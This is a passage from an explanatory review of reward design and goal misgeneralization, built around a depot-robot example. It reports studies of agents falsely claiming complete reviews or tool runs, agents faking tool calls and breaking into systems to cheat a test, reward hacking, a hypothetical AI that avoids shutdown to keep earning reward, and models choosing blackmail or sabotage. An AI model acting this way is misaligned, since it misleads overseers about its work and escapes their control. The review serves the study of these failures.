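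This is the strongest evidence that training on a proxy can increase the proxy while the thing it stands for declines. However, the experiment concerns a model's stated reasons, and citing extra features differs from skipping a physical step or a required check. It also relied on a program that had access to the right answer. A depot could use an exact step reward only if it had a reliable record of which parcels had gone through the scanner.

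### Claims of work that never happened

Language-model agents can also fake a step by claiming to have done it. In April 2025, the research organization Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, by Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues. It reports that OpenAI's o3 model claimed to have run code in conversations where it had no tool for doing so. When users questioned the results, the model often invented further details to defend the claim.

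Later measurements suggest that the surrounding software accounts for some claims of this kind. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined 13 models and found invented tool use in 0 to 42.5 percent of certain incorrect attempts, depending on the model. In almost all the cases from commercial models where no tool had run, the model had written its tool request and final answer in one response. The software accepted the answer and ended the attempt before running the tool. One model called tools in 61 percent of attempts under this software and 93.5 percent under its own standard interface.

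Clear error messages also help. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents whose tools failed made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10 to 25 percent of cases. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response indicated the failure, and agents that received a clear error message reported it honestly. A depot scanner that returned "scan failed" would therefore be safer than one that returned an empty result.

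These findings leave open the possibility that agents misreport their work only when something goes wrong with their tools. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested this with tasks that agents could complete. They asked twelve models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and several open-weight models, to review sets of files that fit within each model's context window. The tasks included checking mathematical proofs and looking for security problems in a billing service.

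The researchers compared each agent's final report with the record of its tool calls. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file. By this lenient standard, agents read every file in only 366 of 1,140 runs. The other 774 runs, or 67.9 percent, ended as follows:

| What the report said about the unread files | Runs | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|
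| Falsely claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| Did not mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

This evaluation separates skipping (leaving a file unread) from faking (falsely claiming a complete review) more cleanly than the customer-service evaluation does. Agents skipped at least one file in about two-thirds of all runs and faked the review in more than a third. Of the incomplete reviews, 80.4 percent were misleading, counting both false claims and silence about the unread files. That rate ranged from 59.0 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2 percent for one version of GPT-5.6.

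Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files that agents left unread, such as errors that an agent could find only by comparing several files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 percent of the defects, while agents that had opened every file missed 32.4 percent.

The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behavior. They developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have made the results worse for Anthropic's models. The percentages therefore shouldn't be taken as typical of everyday work, though other evidence suggests that the problem does occur there. The researchers cite an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 real coding sessions, in which inaccurate reports by agents made up 22.58 percent of the episodes of misaligned behavior.

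Training is a plausible cause of these false claims. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI attributed o3's false claims to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI then trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change but still claimed a complete review in 48.4 percent of their incomplete runs. The file-review experiment involved no training, so it can't show whether rewards for convincing reports caused these claims.

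### Agents that delegate to other agents

Some of these agents could hand parts of a review to subagents, separate model runs that report back to the main agent. This resembles a hierarchy in which the subagent's report is the completion test. In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues compared six models with subagents required and with subagents forbidden.

Delegation helped agents read more files, but it did not make their reports on incomplete reviews reliable. The share of complete reviews rose in both the Claude and GPT families, although the increase was not clear for one GPT model. When agents had to delegate, they still reported 50.3 percent of incomplete reviews as complete, and between 83 and 100 percent of incomplete reviews were misleading, depending on the model.

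Among the Claude models, incomplete reviews were more often misleading with delegation than without it. Delegation may not have made the models less honest, because it also reduced the number of incomplete reviews, and those that remained may have been the ones with the gaps that were hardest to notice. Still, a main agent can easily repeat a subagent's false claim. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Opus 5 may pass on such claims without verifying them.

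The experiment is the closest available comparison of language-model agents with and without a hierarchy. But it tests instructions to delegate rather than policies that learned separate subtasks from separate rewards, so it can't show whether pseudo-rewards for subtasks make faking more or less common.

Checking reports against a record of tool calls works only if the record is accurate. Smyth and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at the company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. The evaluation group METR investigated the incident in 2026. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and experimented with ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. For the depot, the equivalent precaution would be to have the scanner write to a log that the robot can't write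 to.

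## Whether rewarding a step turns it into the goal

Suppose the depot has prevented fake scans, so the robot earns a bonus only for real ones. The robot might still scan perfectly but stop delivering parcels. The main objection to step rewards is that the operators want scans for the sake of safe deliveries, but the bonus rewards scanning whether or not a delivery follows.

A person wants a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it leads to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) illustrates the difference with Alice, whose AI assistant learns from her choices. Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. If she likes their taste, the assistant should cook vegetables more often, but if she prefers ice cream and wants to stay healthy, it should look for healthier ice cream. In the second case, an assistant that treats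 vegetables as her terminal goal will keep serving food she dislikes.

### Reward, value and the degree of conflation

Marklund and colleagues consider tasks that never end and score a policy by its average reward per time step, without a discount. The true reward r(s) expresses what people want for its own sake in state s, and r\* is the highest average any policy can achieve. The value of a state adds up how far the rewards that follow it exceed or fall short of that average under the best policy:

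V\*(s) = E[(r(s₀) − r\*) + (r(s₁) − r\*) + (r(s₂) − r\*) + …], starting from s₀ = s

(Formally, this is the limit of the discounted sum as γ approaches 1.) A state can have a low reward but a high value if something good usually comes next.

A proxy reward r̂ conflates reward and value if it is a mixture of the two, apart from its scale and starting point:

c r̂(s) + k = (1 − β) r(s) + β V\*(s)

The constants c > 0 and k don't affect which policy is best. The degree of conflation, β, is above 0 and at most 1, and is unrelated to the stopping probability of an option. At β = 1, the proxy rewards only value, so a state that leads to the goal can receive almost as much reward as the goal.

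### Getting stuck one move from the goal

Marklund and colleagues' main example has three states. In the common state, the agent receives a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. Leaving takes it to an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move on to the goal. At the goal, it receives a large reward M and then returns to the common state.

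Let M = 20 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 100 time steps in the common state, one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. It earns 19 every 102 time steps, or about 0.19 per time step, which is the best possible average.

Now suppose a designer wants to encourage progress and pays 1 at the intermediate state instead of −1.

| What the agent does | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
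|---|---|---|
| Never leaves the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps completing the cycle | 21/102 = 0.21 | 19/102 = 0.19 |
| Stays at the intermediate state | 1 | −1 |

The best policy under the proxy goes to the intermediate state and stays there. The proxy reward for reaching the goal is still 20 times as large, but each visit to the goal requires another long wait. The policy's true average reward is −1, the lowest any policy can have, which is what Marklund and colleagues mean by severe misalignment.

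The degree of conflation here is small. An agent at the intermediate state has already completed a wait that averages 100 time steps, each worth about 0.186, so this state's value is 18.6 above the common state's. The goal's value is 19.8 above the common state's. Mixing these values with the true rewards gives the designer's proxy when β is about 0.10. Staying at the intermediate state becomes the best policy once β passes about 0.06, where the reward at that state is about 0.2, a hundredth of the reward at the goal.

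Marklund and colleagues' first theorem generalizes this calculation. For any degree of conflation β > 0, every policy that is best under a proxy with at least that degree stays at the intermediate state if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof, in the longer 2025 version of their paper, shows that ε < β/3 and M > 9/β² are sufficient. For β = 0.01, the condition on M is a goal reward above 90,000.

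The theorem allows for versions of the example in which a slight error is harmless. For example, with M = 20 and ε = 0.01, an agent whose proxy has a β of 0.05 still completes the cycle. How much conflation is safe depends on how rare and how valuable the goal is.

### Learning a reward from people's choices

Designers may conflate reward and value deliberately, to speed up learning. But the same error can arise when they learn the reward from people. One common method is the one Christiano and colleagues used for the simulated robot hand, in which people choose between short clips. It assumes that the probability of choosing clip h over clip h′ depends only on the total reward within each clip, R(h) and R(h′):

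P(h chosen over h′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[R(h) − R(h′)]))

It then looks for the reward function that best predicts the choices.

People also consider what will happen after the clip ends. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of a robot that should reach one corner of a grid. If the robot doesn't reach it in either clip, the formula predicts that a person will have no preference. But a real person would choose the clip in which the robot approaches the corner, and the method would then assign reward to the approach itself.

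In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) add the value of a clip's last state to its total reward. A chess player who only wants to win will often choose a clip that ends with the capture of the opponent's queen, because the capture makes a win more likely.

Marklund and colleagues' second theorem covers the case where people choose in this way but the method ignores it. With unlimited data, if each comparison shows two single moves from the same state and the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, so the conflation is complete. In the three-state example, the learned rewards are 0, 18.6 and 19.8. Staying at the intermediate state earns an average of 18.6, while completing the cycle earns 0.38.

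Their third theorem states that an agent trained on such a reward always ends up with the worst true average in the example, provided that

M > (1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²)

For ε = 0.01, the right-hand side is about 1.01. The cycle is worth completing only if M is above 1, so the condition holds in nearly every case where the goal is worth pursuing. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value instead of value alone.

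Marklund and Van Roy propose learning the reward and the value as separate functions. If people choose the way the model assumes, the learned reward reflects what they want even when they are wrong about how the world works. Suppose a depot manager prefers clips of scanning only because they falsely believe the door checks for scans. The method would attribute that preference to the value function and infer that the manager wants deliveries. However, Marklund and colleagues warn that separating the two perfectly may be too difficult, and a small error can be enough to cause the problem.

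### Where agents could get stuck

According to Marklund and colleagues, an environment is sensitive to this error if it has both of these properties:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and a reward well below average, and the agent can visit them often.

The closest real example in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) comes from Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to use a ladder on the way to the key. The researchers trained agents with rewards learned from comparisons of clips about 1.7 seconds long. One agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The learned reward was high when the agent moved up the ladder, and the agent could collect that reward without finishing the level.

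The ladder example shows that an agent can stop at a means to the goal, but it is weaker evidence that people's expectations are the cause. In most of these experiments, a program compared the clips by game score, without accounting for what might come next. The ladder agent's reward model was probably trained on such comparisons, since Ibarz and colleagues took it from the best of several runs and had only one run with human labels. The model may simply have learned that climbing tends to come shortly before points.

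Their results with human labels are more direct evidence. People preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, although they were told to judge only the visible outcome. This created "reward pits", in which agents repeated the same fruitless behavior.

Ibarz and colleagues found that agents persistently exploited the learned reward only when the researchers froze it and trained a new agent on it, as they did in the ladder case. When labeling continued during training, new comparisons could correct the reward as soon as an agent began to exploit it.

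Marklund and colleagues' other examples are hypothetical. In one, an AI therapist treats patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder by asking them to resist a compulsion, at first for perhaps a minute and later for longer. If the learned reward function gives reward for each short success, the therapist could keep setting one-minute exercises, because a cured patient leaves and brings no more reward. A provider would notice this and fix it, but the therapist might then get stuck on another intermediate goal.

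In their last example, people want an AI system to shut down, and it also gets reward for taking steps toward shutdown. The system could get more reward by staying on and repeating those steps. The reward for approaching shutdown therefore gives it a reason to avoid shutting down, whereas researchers usually worry that a system will avoid shutdown because it needs to keep running to achieve some other goal.

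### How far the result reaches

Marklund and colleagues prove their claims about severe misalignment only for the three-state example. They leave to future work a general theorem for other environments with the same two properties. They also expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

Using average reward also matters, because discounting makes the goal's immediate reward count for more than a long series of small rewards. The table gives the proxy return from the intermediate state, using the same proxy rewards as before.

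| Discount factor | Return from staying | Return from completing the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 20.4 |
| 0.99 | 100.0 | 40.6 |

The agent moves on if the discount factor is below about 0.96. At 0.99, the depot robot's discount factor, it stays.

In the depot, the robot can get stuck in this way only if it can earn the scan bonus repeatedly.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) studied much larger systems, language models trained to solve mathematics problems. A second model scored each step of a solution. When the reward was the sum of these scores, the main model learned to write introductory remarks without ever solving the problem.

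Suppose a solution begins with three such remarks, each scored 1, and continues with a wrong calculation, scored −1. The scores from the first remark onward add up to 2, so training makes that remark more likely even though the solution failed. The calculation lowers the total, so training makes it less likely.

Cheng and colleagues instead assigned the worst step's score, −1 in this example, to that step and every step before it. The table shows average scores on five sets of mathematics problems for a model with 7 billion parameters.

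| Training reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.5 |
| Correct final answers only | 48.3 |
| Sum of the step scores | about 30 |
| Worst step score | 49.3 |
| Worst step score, plus correct answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3 |

The worst-step rule only delayed the problem. After about 270 rounds of training on step scores alone, the model began to exploit the scores again by giving empty or irrelevant replies such as "Thank you." Checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems made training stable, but the model trained on summed scores still failed with the same checks.

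The second model scored whether each step was correct, not how promising it was, so the cause differs from the one in the theorems. But the main model stopped at the rewarded steps instead of going on to the goal in much the same way. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites other studies in which models added correct but unnecessary steps without improving their answers.

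Designers can't avoid every such problem by rewarding only outcomes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves under strong assumptions that nearly any fixed outcome reward leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophic results. To avoid this, the designer would have to supply an impractical amount of information about what people want. This result doesn't extend the theorems on step rewards.

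### Whether step rewards make an agent work as a person would

Marklund and colleagues' agent goes to a state that people value and never leaves. They therefore reject, as a general claim, the more optimistic hypothesis that an agent rewarded in the states people value should do the task roughly as a person would. That hypothesis is based on the idea that people assign value to the states they would pass through themselves.

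The hypothesis does hold in their example if the agent looks only one time step ahead and its reward for each action is the value of the next state. At the intermediate state, staying leads to a value of 18.6 and moving on leads to 19.8, so the agent moves on. In the common state, it tries to leave because that gives it a chance of reaching a better state. It therefore completes the cycle using the same values that trap an agent trained to maximize its long-run average reward.

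*MONA* (2025) uses this idea in a training method. An overseer estimates how much each action improves future prospects, and training maximizes this estimate, which serves as approval, plus the immediate reward, ignoring later rewards. The agent therefore has no incentive to set up situations where it can keep collecting approval. It can still exploit a mistake in the overseer's judgment of a single action, which *MONA* treats as easier to fix. The agent's foresight also depends on the overseer's, so the method suits tasks where people can tell which steps are useful.

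Another approach is to reward the change in expected return instead of the expected return itself. This change is measured by an action's advantage, which is its expected return minus the value of the state in which the agent takes it. In the three-state example, moving on from the intermediate state has an advantage of 0 and staying has an advantage of −1.19, so an agent with this reward would move on. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) recommends advantages as step rewards for language models, measured by how much each step changes the chance of a correct answer. Like potential-based shaping, rewarding exact advantages leaves the best policy unchanged. But Marklund and colleagues cite experiments by Knox and colleagues in which agents did badly when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

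The hypothesis is therefore reasonable when an agent can't earn extra reward by lingering at a step or repeating it. The gains from milestones in household tasks, where agents also earned reward for completing the whole task, fit this explanation.

### The limits that come with an instrumental goal

An agent can also pursue a subgoal in a way that damages the final goal. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, imagine someone who cares only about baking a chocolate cake and has run out of cocoa powder. This person doesn't mind if the oven melts after the cake is done, but if the oven melts or the eggs break during the trip to buy cocoa, there will be no cake. Because buying cocoa is only an instrumental goal, the buyer must do it without making the other parts of the task harder, an unstated limit that wouldn't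 apply to someone who wanted cocoa for its own sake.

Their second example is a restaurant where several chefs work toward its long-term success. No chef knows what customers will order tomorrow, so each avoids wasting ingredients or ruining tools that a future dish might need. Chefs also put the eggs back where others will look for them. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that many different goals may lead to the same limits on behavior. They propose building AI systems with only instrumental goals, and expect such systems to stay out of other agents' way and make their actions easy to follow.

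The published discussion of the essay includes several objections:

- The chefs cooperate because they share a final goal, which could explain their behavior without anything special about instrumental goals. An AI system with a different final goal might have no reason to respect other people's plans.
- One way to notice that a subgoal is causing damage is to check it against the final goal, but the proposed system wouldn't have one.
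- Fixed limits tend to be either easy to get around or so strict that the system can do almost nothing. A head chef who closes the restaurant for renovation interferes with every other chef's work, but the restaurant may benefit.
- The argument breaks down in conflicts such as war, where harming an opponent's plans is useful, and when one agent is so powerful that other agents' goals can't constrain it.

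A defender of the idea answers the first objection by pointing out that the limits are meant to belong to the goals themselves, whichever agent pursues them. If many final goals lead to the same limits, a system could follow those limits without knowing which final goal it serves. Nobody has shown that such common limits exist, and the essay presents defining them precisely as a research problem.

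The objections mainly concern the proposal to do without final goals. They do little to weaken the narrower point that pursuing a means for its own sake removes the limits on it. This point applies directly to hierarchical agents.

### A scanning subtask trained on its own

The depot's operators may want scans only as a means to safe deliveries, but scanning is the final goal of an option trained only on a pseudo-reward for it. The robot doesn't have to keep scanning the same parcel, because the option ends once the parcel is scanned, and a high-level policy rewarded for deliveries earns no extra reward by calling it again for that parcel.

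A poor stopping rule would remove this protection. If the option earned a pseudo-reward for every time step a parcel spent under the scanner and ended only when the robot drove away, it could learn to leave the parcel there forever.

Even with a good stopping rule, the option lacks the limits that Wentworth and Lorell describe, so it can speed up its own step in ways that hinder the rest of the task. Suppose the robot can scan in 4 time steps instead of 6 if it first drops the key, but then needs 5 more to retrieve it. Dropping the key raises the option's own return from 0.951 to 0.970, so the option learns to do it. The delivery now takes 19 time steps instead of 16, and its discounted value falls from 0.860 to 0.835.

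A reward-respecting subtask could restore this limit, because the state where the option stops has a lower value when the key is on the floor. The main reward would still have to depend on the scan, as it does with the depot's reward machine. Scanning would then be a means to the rewarded outcome rather than a goal in itself.

The robot would learn to keep hold of the key, because dropping it delays the reward, but it would not learn to avoid blocking a corridor that only the depot's workers use, because its reward does not depend on their work.

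## Whether goals learned in training hold at deployment

A robot that scans every parcel in training may stop scanning once it starts work at a depot. Reward changes the policy during training, but these updates usually stop at deployment. The robot then acts on the policy it has learned and any instructions that name its subtasks, so skipping a scan doesn't change how it handles the next parcel.

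Some of the designer's earlier choices still matter after deployment. A rule that makes delivery unavailable for unscanned parcels keeps working without a reward. A policy trained with a reward machine takes the machine's state as an input, so the depot has to keep the machine and its event detectors running even though nobody uses the reward. Apart from these choices, the outcome depends on how the learned policy behaves in situations that training did not cover. Two policies can earn the same reward in every training run and still act differently in a new building.

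*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that stay competent in a new environment but pursue something other than what they were rewarded for in training. This failure, called goal misgeneralization, can occur even when the reward is correct. Conflating reward and value is a different problem because it produces a faulty reward, which the agent then follows.

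### Keys and chests

In 2019, Matthew Barnett proposed a simple game for producing this failure. An agent moves through a maze that contains keys and chests. It picks up a key by moving onto it. Any key opens any chest, and opening a chest uses up both. The agent is rewarded for each chest it opens but not for picking up the key it needs to open it.

Barnett suggested training the agent in mazes with many chests and few keys. The agent would come across a chest on the way to almost every new key, so collecting as many keys as possible would work about as well as trying to open chests. The test would then use mazes with many keys and few chests.

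Langosco and colleagues ran the experiment in an adapted video game. Their training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and their test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The table uses invented numbers with the same ratios.

| Maze | Keys | Chests | Chests the agent can open | Surplus keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Test | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the test mazes, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half of the keys were useless and fetching them delayed the remaining reward. The game displays the keys an agent is carrying in a corner of the screen, and occasionally an agent spent the rest of the run trying to reach those keys, leaving chests unopened.

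Langosco and colleagues suggest that key collecting was easier to learn because the agents reached keys more often than they earned rewards. In training, having more keys also reliably led to more opened chests. The agents therefore learned to keep collecting keys after they had enough, although this required step was never itself rewarded. Similarly, a depot robot trained where keys were scarce might gather every key in a building where it needs only one.

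### A goal or a habit

Langosco and colleagues describe the agent as having learned a simple objective of collecting as many keys as possible and sometimes visiting chests. It may instead have learned to move toward anything that looks like a key. Its attempts to reach keys on the inventory display fit this second explanation better, since moving toward keys it already holds does not get it more keys.

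Another objection, raised in the discussion of Barnett's proposal, is that the agent may collect surplus keys because it sees too little of the maze, even if it has no preference for keys over chests. If it sees only the five-by-five block of squares around it, picking up every visible key is a sensible policy in training, because it will probably pass a chest before it finds another key. In the test mazes, the same policy leaves it with surplus keys. An agent that sees the whole maze can more easily learn to go to the nearest key and then the nearest chest, which works in both kinds of maze.

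The agents in the experiment chose each action from a single image of the game, with no memory of earlier images. Langosco and colleagues did not vary how much of the maze the agents could see, so their results don't settle this objection. They also did not report a comparison Barnett had suggested between the trained agent and two hand-written agents, one best at collecting keys and the other best at opening chests.

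They did use a general test for telling goals from habits, which they took from work by Orseau and colleagues in 2018. For a recorded run τ, it compares two probabilities:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) P(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) P(d)

The first sum is over rewards R that an agent might be pursuing, and the second is over fixed rules d for reacting to observations. P(R) and P(d) are the probabilities assigned to them in advance. Behavior counts as goal-directed if p_agent is larger.

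On a small grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a goal-directed agent had produced paths leading to a goal's old location. For paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route, the probability was 0.07. These results support the test, but Langosco and colleagues generated the paths by rule instead of taking them from trained agents, and they did not apply the test to keys and chests.

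Their experiments with another game, CoinRun, suggest that a trained agent may not have a single goal. In training, the coin that earned the reward was always beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. The part of the agent that estimated the value of each state gave the highest values to states near the wall, whether or not the coin was there. Yet when the researchers made the wall passable, the part that chose actions took the agent straight through it all 114 times it got there.

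The distinction matters if someone moves the depot's scanner. A robot that learned the goal of scanning parcels would look for the scanner in its new place, while one that learned a habit of driving to the scanner's old corner would still go there.

### Steps that outlast their purpose

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent's goals by its behavior. An agent has a goal in a given setting if its behavior there performs some task well, even if it has no internal representation of the goal or desire to pursue it.

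One of their examples resembles keys and chests. An agent on a grid earns 1 for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. Shields earn nothing, but a shielded agent that collides with a monster destroys it and uses up the shield. Training runs lasted 25 time steps, and monsters were nearly always present, so collecting shields was useful throughout. When run for 200 time steps, the trained agents often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained on runs of 100 time steps had encountered grids without monsters, and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on runs of 200.

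A language model can also repeat an unnecessary step, even when it learns from examples instead of reward. Shah, Varma and colleagues gave Gopher, an early model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Every sample had two unknown variables, so the computer always asked the user two questions before it answered. The prompt also included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and answered only after the user replied.

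This case shows that a model can learn from its examples to ask questions without learning when a question is useful. Gopher is an old model, and newer ones may not make this mistake.

An agent may pursue the wrong goal at deployment even when it can observe its rewards. In a simulated 3D world, an agent had to visit colored spheres in an order that changed with each run. It trained alongside a bot that already knew the order, and learned to follow the bot. When the researchers substituted a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it and received repeated penalties, even though it could observe its past rewards and so had enough information to notice the problem.

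Shah, Varma and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to produce this failure, so the examples don't show how common it is. They recommend more varied training, which solved the problem with the shields. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of training levels also greatly reduced the failures. But it is hard to know what to vary. For example, a manager who believes that the delivery door checks for scans won't think to train the robot with a door that doesn't.

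A robot that generalizes in an unintended way could still preserve a step its designers want. Suppose every route in the training depot passes a desk where a clerk scans the parcel. The robot might learn to drive past the desk and keep doing so in a new depot with a shorter route that avoids it. It might instead learn to take the shortest route to the delivery room, which would skip the scan in the new depot. Both policies earn the same reward in training, so the reward gives no basis for predicting which one the robot will learn.

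### Inverse reward design

A robot could handle the new depot better if it took into account why the designer chose its reward. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat the stated reward as evidence about what the designer wants, given the environment the designer had in mind.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives an example in which Alice writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. She expects only dirt and grass, so the reward includes no penalty for lava. A robot that takes this reward literally may drive through any lava it later finds. Because the environment Alice had in mind contained no lava, any lava penalty would have produced the same behavior there, so the robot should treat the missing penalty as unknown rather than zero.

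The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that lead to good behavior in the training environment. If r is the true reward and r̂ is the proxy reward the designer writes, then

P(r̂ | r) ∝ e^(βU(r̂, r))

U(r̂, r) is the true reward that a robot following r̂ can expect to earn in the training environment. β is a measure of how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

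P(r | r̂) ∝ P(r̂ | r) P(r)

P(r) is the probability the robot gave to r before it saw the proxy.

Suppose the designer writes a reward of 1 for each delivery in the depot where every route passes the desk. The designer may care only about deliveries, or may consider an unscanned delivery worthless. Every delivery in this depot includes a scan, so the reward suits either purpose and gives no evidence about which one the designer has. The robot then moves to a depot with a bypass. The numbers below reuse the earlier delivery times.

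| Route in the new depot | Time steps | Return if only deliveries matter | Return if unscanned deliveries are worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass | 10 | 0.914 | 0 |
| Past the desk | 16 | 0.860 | 0.860 |

If the robot assigns probability p to unscanned deliveries being worthless, the bypass has an expected return of (1 − p) × 0.914. This falls below the 0.860 return from going past the desk once p is above about 0.06, so a fairly small doubt is enough to send the robot past the desk. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more cautious rule, scoring each route by the worst of several plausible rewards. The bypass then scores 0, and the robot again goes past the desk.

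The conclusion changes if the training depot already had the bypass. Suppose the designer could have rewarded either all deliveries or only scanned ones, β is 5, and the robot initially considers both purposes equally likely. A designer who needed scans would then choose the reward for all deliveries with probability 1 / (1 + e^(5 × 0.860)) = 0.013, while one who cared only about deliveries would choose it with probability 0.566. Once the robot sees the reward for all deliveries, the probability that the designer needed scans falls from 50 percent to about 2 percent, and the bypass has the higher expected return.

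The robot therefore has to know which environment the designer had in mind. If the manager wrongly believed that the door checked for scans, the relevant environment is the depot as the manager imagined it, where no parcel could get through without a scan. The method fails if the manager knew about the bypass but forgot to mention the scan, because the robot would take the omission as evidence that the scan doesn't matter.

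Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grids where 5 percent of the test map was lava and the training map had none. The robot reliably avoided the lava when it could identify each type of terrain. It also avoided lava when it had only raw sensor readings and the designer had defined the reward directly on those readings. All the methods did worse when the reward depended on a program that classified the terrain, because the program could misclassify lava as the target.

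A cautious robot also avoids new things that would have been good, such as a large pot of gold, so a depot robot might refuse a harmless shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest asking the designer about such cases. Caution also works only if the robot has considered a reward close to the true one. If none of its candidate rewards depended on whether someone had scanned the parcel, it would have no reason to avoid the bypass.

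### Changing the instructions used in training

Language-model developers face a related problem when their training data contains behavior they don't want at deployment. One response, inoculation prompting, is to ask for that behavior explicitly during training and leave the request out afterward. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming solutions that cheated by hard-coding the answer to the one test shown in the prompt, and each training prompt asked for such a solution.

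With ordinary prompts, the resulting model cheated less and solved more problems than a model trained on the same solutions without the request. With two of the four wordings tested, it did better than before training, even though every training example was a cheat. The method also made models less likely to rely on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, agree with users' wrong answers, or write hostile replies.

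The prompts that worked best were usually those that most strongly produced the unwanted behavior before training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, no prompt made the untrained model cheat, so prompts couldn't be chosen this way. Small changes in wording also mattered. For example, telling the model to "behave" as if the user were right worked much better than telling it to "respond" that way.

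In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found that an instruction given during training can separate two habits that always occur together in the training data. They trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with an instruction to speak Spanish. Without that instruction, the trained model answered other questions in English but often still used capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so there is less need for training to change how the model behaves in general.

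If a depot's only records came from workers who skipped the scan, it could add "skip the scan" to the training prompts, which might keep the model from learning to skip it by default. But Wichers and colleagues acknowledge that developers must know about the unwanted behavior in advance, so the method can't help with a missing scan that no one has noticed. Their experiments trained models to imitate examples and did not include reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts.

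Even when inoculation prompting works in ordinary tests, the unwanted behavior may return in others. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that prompts worded like the inoculation prompt could bring the behavior back, even when their meaning was the opposite. Training on the model's own answers, or including its reasoning, generally reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts reviving the behavior most strongly produce internal activations closer to those from the training prompt.

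Diluting bad examples with good ones had a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent helpful conversation. It gave misaligned answers to general questions less than 0.4 percent of the time under ordinary conditions, but 22.3 percent when the prompt asked for answers formatted as Python code. A depot that tested its agent with only one style of instruction could miss such a difference.

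### Teaching the reasons for a behavior

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would carry over to situations unlike the training data. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where an AI agent could achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table gives the average share of cases in which the model took the harmful option.

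| Additional training | Amount of text (tokens) | Harmful option chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which an AI avoids the harmful option | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas with better explanations of the choice | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with these explanations | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

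Showing the model the right action had only a small effect, even in dilemmas very similar to the test. Adding good reasons for the action worked much better. Data in which a person faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice was less like the test, but it matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth as much text. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, the model still chose the harmful option 19 percent of the time.

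The model trained on advice also did best on a separate set of alignment tests. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's statement and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not written to target blackmail. The benefits of the document training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

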